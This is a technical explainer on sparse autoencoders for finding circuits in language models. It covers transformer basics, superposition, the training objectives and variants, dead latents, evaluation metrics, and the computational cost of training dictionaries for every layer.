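# Sparse autoencoders for finding circuits in neural networks: how they are trained, what the training costs, and where they fall short

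## What a circuit is and why neurons seemed the wrong units

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope these directions will be easier for people to read than the larger network's own parts. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Since 2023, researchers have used the learned directions to assemble circuits, which are small pieces of a network's computation that each account for one behaviour, such as choosing the right verb ending. The case for using these directions rests on several separate claims about how a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, works internally.

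### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It first turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that interpretability researchers often study, the list has 512 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates it twice, first with attention and then with a feed-forward network that most papers call the MLP block, for "multilayer perceptron" (*Failure by Interference*, 2025).

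Attention carries information from one token to another. Every attention layer contains several parallel heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies some information from them to the current one. The MLP block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number (the simplest is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. The outputs of the nonlinearity are the MLP neurons.

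Each head and MLP block reads the vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last token into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. An activation is the vector of numbers at one place in the model while it processes one token. For example, the residual stream after the third layer is an activation, and so is the list of neuron values in one MLP block.

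### Circuits and ablation

Every component's output goes into a shared sum, so the output of a second-layer head can reach the ninth layer directly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore treats the model as a graph whose nodes are its components. An edge joins two nodes wherever the output of one can contribute to the other. A circuit is a small subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

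The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody, the model correctly continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured this by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one, and the difference averaged 3.56.

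To find the heads behind this preference, they worked backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. They replaced what a head sends to the logits with what it outputs for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the difference fell. They then used the same technique to find the earlier heads that influence the ones that mattered most.

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit they had traced using ablation, which means replacing a node's value and watching what changes. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same shape but with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes which name it is. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output. If the preference for "Mary"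 drops sharply after the replacement, it depended on something the head supplied.

The circuit has 26 heads. One group detects that "John" has occurred twice, a second steers attention away from "John" in response, and a third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. This percentage measures faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is removed.

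A faithful circuit can still leave out part of how the model produces a behaviour. In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally do not move the name to the output, took over the copying. A circuit without these backup heads can still reproduce the behaviour. Later work therefore also reports completeness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated (lower is better). Wang and colleagues used a more demanding version, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. They searched for sets of heads that made the results differ and found differences of as much as 3.09 points.

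### The choice of nodes

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that what counts as a node depends on the level of detail one wants. One can break an MLP block into its neurons, or merge the attention heads of a layer into one unit. This choice limits what the circuit can explain. The Mary-and-John circuit, for example, consists only of attention heads. Ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer left GPT-2 small unable to do the task, but the circuit does not show what those blocks contribute.

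Heads are also coarse units. A label such as "name mover" describes what a head does on one family of sentences, but the same head may do something unrelated elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, concludes that heads are no easier to interpret than neurons and that whole layers are too coarse.

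Neurons are the obvious finer unit, and the study of circuits began with them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many neurons with a plain meaning in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some respond to curves at one angle. Another detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top of a region and wheels at the bottom. But another neuron in the network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that Olah and colleagues optimised to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no common element that would make these one concept.

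Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. This makes neurons hard to label and circuits even harder to read. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them separately.

The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

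The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising, because nothing in the design makes any of them special. One could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and the model would behave exactly as before with completely different coordinates. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which gives features some reason to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, though a neuron may not have one clear meaning.

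### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, such as the text being in Korean or the subject of the sentence being plural. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition. Elhage and colleagues consider defining features as any function of the input, which is too loose, or as concepts that people understand, which would exclude anything a model represents that people don't yet understand. They tentatively settle on properties that would reliably have their own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the activations extend further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

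If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store the extra features anyway, in directions that overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colours. Suppose that a network has two neurons, so that an activation is a point in a plane, and three features to store: red, green and blue. Place them at 120 degrees to one another:

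$$\text{red}=(1,0),\qquad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A colour is the sum of these three arrows, each scaled by how much of its feature is present. We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the sum points along it. ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

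- With red alone at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU deletes the negative ones and the answer is exact.
- With red and green both at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The right pair survives, at half strength.
- With all three at strength 1, the arrows cancel and nothing is left to read.

Mixtures of all three colours are ambiguous even when they do not cancel. A dark red made of one third red lands on the point (⅓, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If no colour has more than two ingredients, each point corresponds to exactly one colour. So the scheme works if few features are active at a time, which is what "sparse" means here. Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first, which is the horizontal coordinate, goes up for red and down for green or blue.

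This trade-off is better in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that when *n* features have well-spread directions in *d* dimensions, a simple readout of this kind (with a small constant added before the ReLU) will very probably identify the active features as long as there are fewer than roughly *d*/log *n* of them.

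Networks can learn such arrangements by themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on synthetic data to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, and some interpretability researchers openly disputed it in 2026.

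Superposition is also only one possible cause of polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. In the simplest, features are at right angles to one another but not lined up with the neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the architecture determines the axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match. Bricken and colleagues add a case in which a single neuron, either on or off, has to distinguish four contexts that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss drops to about 0.7. Training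 therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to design language models with monosemantic neurons and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

### The argument for sparse autoencoders

Two groups brought the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked on the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer transformer, which they split into 4,096 directions in the run they studied most closely. Both groups trained a network to rebuild activations accurately from as few directions as possible. The underlying problem, sparse dictionary learning, was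 much older. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used it in the 1990s to model the visual cortex.

Each unit that such a network learns is called a latent, and the full set of learned directions is its dictionary. Many papers, including both of these, call the latents "features", but a feature is something the model itself is supposed to represent. The autoencoder produces latents whatever the model contains, so evidence is needed to show that a given latent matches a feature.

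With that vocabulary, the argument for building circuits from sparse autoencoders has five premises.

1. The model's native units are unsuitable. Neurons, heads and layers each mix several roles, so a circuit made of them is hard to read even when it is correct.
2. Activations are sparse sums of feature directions. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, $\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ its strength, which is zero for most features on any one token.
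3. Training recovers those directions. Cunningham and colleagues state the aim precisely: for every feature direction in the model, the dictionary should contain one that is approximately the same.
4. The model computes with them. An autoencoder sees only activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the text that later layers never use. The premise is that they do use them. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that responds to apostrophes, for instance, the token whose logit fell most was "s".
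5. Circuits built from latents are small and faithful. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reported that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance at matching verbs to their subjects. Some of those nodes carry whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Explaining half the performance took about 1,500 of what the paper calls neurons, a term that there covers any single coordinate of an activation.

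A later premise might hold even if an earlier one is false. For example, a dictionary might give small, faithful circuits (premise 5) even if activations are not really sums of features (premise 2). The latents would then be only a convenient way of describing the model. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic on this point. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it unclear whether superposition is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

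Training the autoencoders must also take a manageable amount of computation. One run took Cunningham and colleagues less than an hour on a single graphics processor, but larger models require more. A full analysis needs a dictionary for every layer, and Sharkey and colleagues note that each dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. Marks and colleagues named the training of autoencoders as the main bottleneck to applying their method to larger models. How much computation is acceptable depends on the alternatives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through MLP neurons, without a dictionary.

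## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Training a sparse autoencoder requires a trained language model and a large amount of unlabeled text. It updates only the autoencoder's weights, not the language model's.

### The procedure

Researchers first choose one place in the model to record from. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses the residual stream after the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. The model processes text in 128-token pieces, and the researchers record the 512 numbers at that place for every token.

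They then shuffle the activations. Tokens from one document tend to be about the same things, so the autoencoder would learn little from a batch of neighbours. Bricken and colleagues took activations from 250 tokens in each stretch of text, mixed them all together and drew batches of 8,192. Many recipes also rescale the activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies them all by one constant so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in an activation. This is meant to give the same value of the coefficient $\lambda$, introduced below, the same effect for language models of different sizes.

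Each activation $\mathbf{x}$ goes through an encoder and then a decoder. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses what has become the standard form:

$$\mathbf{z}=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ has $n$ entries and $\mathbf{z}$ has $m$, one for each latent. If $n$ is 512 and $m$ is 4,096, each of the two matrices holds about 2.1 million numbers. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds an offset to get the pre-activation. The nonlinearity $f$, originally ReLU, turns most of the pre-activations into zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength $z_i$ by that latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$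 is the sum of these products and the constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$.

The loss measures how bad the result is:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1 .$$

The squared error grows as the reconstruction departs from the original. The L1 norm $\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' strengths, so the second term grows as more latents become active or as active ones get stronger. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. For each batch, training computes how the average loss would change with a small change in each weight, and an optimiser, usually Adam, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues repeated this step a million times, moving to a new batch each time.

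Bricken and colleagues point out that this loss does not depend on the language model's output, so the latents' effects on that output can provide a separate check on whether the model uses them.

### Width and unit length

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer with 512 dimensions holds more than 512 features, and a dictionary needs at least one direction for each feature. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents.

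A wide dictionary needs the sparsity term to be useful. Without it, an autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy every activation perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. These latents would be no easier to interpret than the coordinates. The L1 term penalizes this solution because half of the latents would be active on nearly every token.

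The L1 penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Halving a latent's strength and doubling the length of its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's penalty, and repeating this would drive the penalty towards zero. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by resetting every decoder column to length one after each update. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its column in the penalty, which has the same effect. Its interpretability team considered this the most important change to its 2023 training method.

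### Why the directions must be learned

To write activations as sparse sums of directions, researchers need to find both the directions and which latents are active on each token, and how strongly. They could find the directions by ordinary linear regression if they already knew the latents' values, or look for the sparsest combination that gives each activation if they already knew the directions, but they start with neither. They also have no labels, because nobody has a list of what a language model represents. Training a classifier to detect Korean text, for example, requires someone to think of Korean text first. Cunningham and colleagues therefore interpret the latents only after training.

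Finding the best sparse code is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. There are more than $10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 latents out of 4,096, for example. Classical dictionary learning uses approximate searches that take many steps for each activation. The encoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity.

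Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and chose the sparse autoencoder, a weaker method, for two reasons. It can handle very large datasets, and a more elaborate search might recover information from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. The encoder has the same form as the first half of an MLP block, so a later layer can plausibly detect whatever the encoder detects.

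A one-step encoder has to correct for overlap between decoder directions. Suppose two decoder directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, and the activation is $(1,0)$. Only the first latent should be active. If the encoder used the same directions as the decoder, the pre-activations would be 1 and 0.8, and the second latent would also switch on. With encoder rows $(1,-\tfrac43)$ and $(0,\tfrac53)$, the pre-activations are 1 and 0, so only the first latent switches on. An encoder row that detects a feature well can therefore point in a quite different direction from the decoder direction that represents the feature.

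Cunningham and colleagues forced the encoder and decoder to share directions, but Bricken and colleagues let them differ and found this kind of tilt in three latents for different sorts of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). In Neel Nanda's replication, published alongside their paper, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, where 1 would mean they were identical. Exact cancellation is impossible when thousands of directions overlap, so some false readings always remain.

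### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes the latents' strengths too small. Take a dictionary with a single direction of length one, and an activation that lies along it with strength 2. The right answer is $z=2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, however, training minimises

$$(2-z)^2+0.4z .$$

The derivative, $-2(2-z)+0.4$, is zero at $z=1.8$. The loss there is $0.04+0.72=0.76$, lower than the 0.80 for the perfect reconstruction, so minimizing the loss produces an imperfect reconstruction.

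The penalty lowers each active latent by $\lambda/2$, or 0.2, however strong the feature is. A latent that should be 0.5 comes out as 0.3, and one that should be 0.2 or less stays at zero. The bias also appears in real dictionaries, where overlapping directions make the arithmetic more complicated. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the set of active latents fixed for each activation in trained autoencoders and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, the best strengths were higher on average than those the encoder had produced.

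Penalising the number of active latents, known as L0, would avoid the problem. If the penalty for an active latent is 0.4 regardless of its strength, the loss is $(2-z)^2+0.4$ and its minimum is at exactly 2. But a count changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the optimiser, which makes L1 a convenient substitute.

One could also train with L1 and correct the strengths afterwards. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by freezing the directions of an L1 autoencoder and learning a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but the reconstructions were still much less accurate than those from an autoencoder they had designed to avoid shrinkage during training. The L1 penalty had evidently led to worse directions as well as smaller strengths.

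### The main variants

The Gated autoencoder, designed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, separates whether a latent is active from how strong it is. A gate computes one set of pre-activations and lets a latent through only if its value is above zero. A parallel path computes the strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes the strengths down. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the loss has an extra term that measures how well the gate's positive pre-activations alone would reconstruct the activation, using a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate and the strength path share their directions and differ only in a scale and an offset for each latent. Each update takes up to 50% more computation. In many of the places where they tried it, the Gated autoencoder needed half as many active latents to preserve the language model's predictions equally well.

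TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models from earlier work on images, drop the penalty. The function $f$ keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error. Without the penalty, the loss no longer pulls the strengths towards zero, and researchers can choose L0 directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

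Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch. With $B$ activations in a batch, the function keeps the $B\times k$ largest pre-activations, regardless of which activations they come from. In their experiments, some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. The first position in a text, where the model has no earlier context, got very few. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey), so that the latents on one token don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold to the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

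Each latent in a JumpReLU autoencoder has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which is learned during training. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained these autoencoders with a penalty on L0 itself. To get around the missing gradient, they used the loss averaged over all the data, which changes smoothly as a threshold moves because slightly more or fewer pre-activations exceed it. They estimated that change from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. Roughly, the threshold rises if the latent, when only just active, improves the reconstruction by less than $\lambda$.

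The following example applies each rule to the same made-up pre-activations, for four latents on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, −1.0 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 0.3, 1.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |

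A Gated autoencoder with shared directions is mathematically a JumpReLU autoencoder, trained with a different loss.

Matryoshka autoencoders usually select latents with BatchTopK, but their loss sums the errors of several reconstructions. The first reconstruction uses only the first block of latents, the next uses a larger block that contains it, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the early latents must give a passable reconstruction without the later ones, they tend to learn general features, while the later latents learn the details. This is meant to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover.

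The differences between the newer designs are modest, and removing the L1 penalty on the strengths made more difference than the choice of replacement. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK at the same L0, and its inventors called it a mild improvement. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK or JumpReLU. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU disturbed the model's predictions less in all but the sparsest setting.

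Gated and JumpReLU latents jump from zero to a positive value, which is a drawback for finding circuits. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues warn that these jumps cause problems for methods that estimate a latent's influence by adding up gradients over many small steps, as Marks and colleagues did when they built their circuits.

### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. If a latent is zero on every input, the gradient for its encoder weights is also zero, so the optimiser does not update them. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They also cite an earlier autoencoder from Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation and leave fewer directions for describing the activations.

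Bricken and colleagues dealt with them by resampling, at four points in the first 100,000 updates:

1. Find every latent that has not activated in the last 12,500 updates.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on about 819,000 activations.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these activations at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Rescale that activation to length one and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
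5. Point the encoder row the same way, but at a fifth of the average length for living latents, and set its offset to zero.
6. Clear what the optimiser has stored about the old weights.

The dead latents thus restart where the reconstruction is worst, and weakly enough not to disrupt the other latents. The loss still jumps after each round of resampling, and resampling too often makes training fail.

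Gao and colleagues used a gentler method. They started each encoder row parallel to its decoder column and added a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents missed. For each activation, the term uses the 512 dead latents with the highest pre-activations. This gives those latents a gradient again and adds about 10% to the computation. In an autoencoder with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead at the end of training. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that, in autoencoders trained on the output of a text-search model, the extra term cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Anthropic got below 1% without either method, using a similar initialization and raising $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training.

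Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training starts, whereas these remedies all treat dead latents as a problem that arises during training. In some models, a few coordinates have large values that barely change from one input to the next. Suppose that one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that coordinate is −0.01 receives about −10 from it on every input and can never activate, while a latent with a weight of +0.01 is always on. Subtracting the average activation beforehand removes these large constant values. In the protein model AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

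This problem is much less severe in language models. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. But the offset cannot explain all dead latents in language models, because GPT-2 small has only a slight offset, and Gao and colleagues found 90% of latents dead there. Their dictionary had two million latents, but only 32 could be active on each token, and most were probably never among the 32.

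The number of latents counted as dead also depends on how long the test runs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found many seemingly dead latents in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders at low L0. These latents still activated, but too rarely for the test to detect. Bricken and colleagues had earlier noticed a cluster of latents active on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none had a recognisable meaning, and the cluster seemed to come from the training rather than from the language model.

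### Choosing L0 and the width

No theory says how many latents a dictionary should have or how many should be active at once. With a fixed width, allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction. Anthropic reported these results for the residual stream of a four-layer model, with 131,072 latents:

| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
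| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The last column shows how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. With $\lambda=10$, a person studying a token has about nine latents to look at instead of 82, but those latents capture less of the original activation.

Gao and colleagues found that raising $k$ made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens. But the best latents matched known concepts better, and ablating a latent changed the scores of fewer output tokens. These gains reversed when $k$ reached 512 in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. At that point, latents were active so often that the code was hardly sparse.

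Widening the dictionary improved most of the scores, but wider is not always better. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation, so it could reconstruct everything with one active latent and still explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues kept finding new and rarer features as they added latents, and they suspect there may be no correct number. In practice, researchers train and compare as many widths and sparsities as their computing budget allows.

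### Scoring the result

There is no answer key. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, observe, researchers have to judge quality indirectly through several different measures. The simplest is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2},$$

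where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. This treats every error of a given size alike, although some barely affect the model and others change its predictions.

To see which errors matter, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as loss recovered:

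$$1-\frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeros in the residual stream wreck the model, so the scale is generous. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 13.0 with zeros, the score is 98%, although 0.2 is a serious loss of ability for a language model. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

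A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its latents are hard to interpret. Automated interpretability tests for this by giving a language model excerpts on which a latent is active, along with the activation strengths, and having it write a short explanation of the latent. The model then uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the latent activates on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2 for this and tested it on excerpts that were not used to write the explanation.

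The method tends to reward explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responded to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still scored highly. A good score also does not show that the language model has learned anything. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights, its latents had a higher median score than those from a trained transformer. Many of the random transformer's latents responded to only one token, which is easy to describe and predict.

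People are slower to judge latents but harder to fool. In a blind test, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people whether individual latents from 81 Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had a single meaning. The ratings were similar for all three designs.

Sparse probing tests whether a dictionary contains concepts that a good one should. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and recorded how well the best one did. If a single latent separates positive reviews from negative ones, the dictionary has probably isolated something close to sentiment. The test takes little compute, but it covers only concepts that people thought of in advance.

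SAEBench, a public test suite that Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in 2025, combines several of these scores with practical tests, such as removing one area of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Across the more than 200 autoencoders tested, better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but were considerably better at keeping different concepts in separate latents.

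## Why the training needs so much data and computing

To build circuits from latents, researchers need a dictionary at every place in the model where they want latents as nodes. Training these dictionaries takes so much data and computing because researchers must run the language model to generate activations, store those activations, fit a wide dictionary, repeat the fit for every layer and site, and try several settings each time.

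### Adding up the computation

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, write the computation needed to cover the residual stream after every layer as

$$A+LT,$$

where $A$ is the cost of generating the activations, $T$ the cost of training one autoencoder on them, and $L$ the number of layers. Generation counts only once because a single pass of the text through the model produces the activations of every layer. For Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, a billion training tokens bring the total to about $12.5\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Their figures imply that $A$ is about 1.7 and $T$ about 0.67 in the same units, so the 16 autoencoders account for 86% of the total.

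For a single dictionary on a larger model, however, generating the activations can take more computing than training the dictionary. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. Generating activations with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, therefore takes about 16 billion operations per token. A dictionary of 131,072 latents for one of its layers has about 1.07 billion parameters, so training it takes about 6.4 billion operations per token. Training dictionaries for all 32 layers takes about 206 billion operations per token, 13 times as many as generating the activations.

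These calculations assume one site per layer and one combination of width and sparsity. Circuit work usually also needs dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs, and each extra width or sparsity level adds another $T$ per site. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion, reports about 11 A100 GPU-hours for generating the images and activations and about 672 for training all the reported configurations.

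Researchers can't safely skip comparing settings, because the value of $k$ that gives the best reconstruction can be the worst for rare features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a test with three widths, three values of $k$ and three random starts for each combination, all on the same number of tokens. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction, with the squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width. But it also reduced the dictionaries' sensitivity to rare features by an average of 14.8 percentage points, while the width made a difference of only about 1.9 points.

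Scoring sparse autoencoders can take more computing time than training them. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training a set of autoencoders on language models took about 48 hours on an H100 graphics chip. Running six tests on snapshots from different stages of training, including some repeat runs, took another 500 to 650 hours.

### Sharing a dictionary between layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. Ghilardi and colleagues use this similarity to train fewer autoencoders. They measure the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers and group the most similar layers. They train one autoencoder per group, drawing each activation from a randomly chosen layer in that group. With $G$ groups, the total compute falls to $A+GT$.

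Using fewer groups saves more computation, but each dictionary then has to cover layers that differ more. They choose the smallest number of groups, $G$, for which the largest angular distance within each group, averaged over the groups, is below 0.2. Above 0.2, quality fell faster in their tests. The totals below are in units of $10^{18}$ operations, for a billion tokens per autoencoder.

| Model | Layers | Groups | One autoencoder per layer | One per group | Saving |
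|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% |
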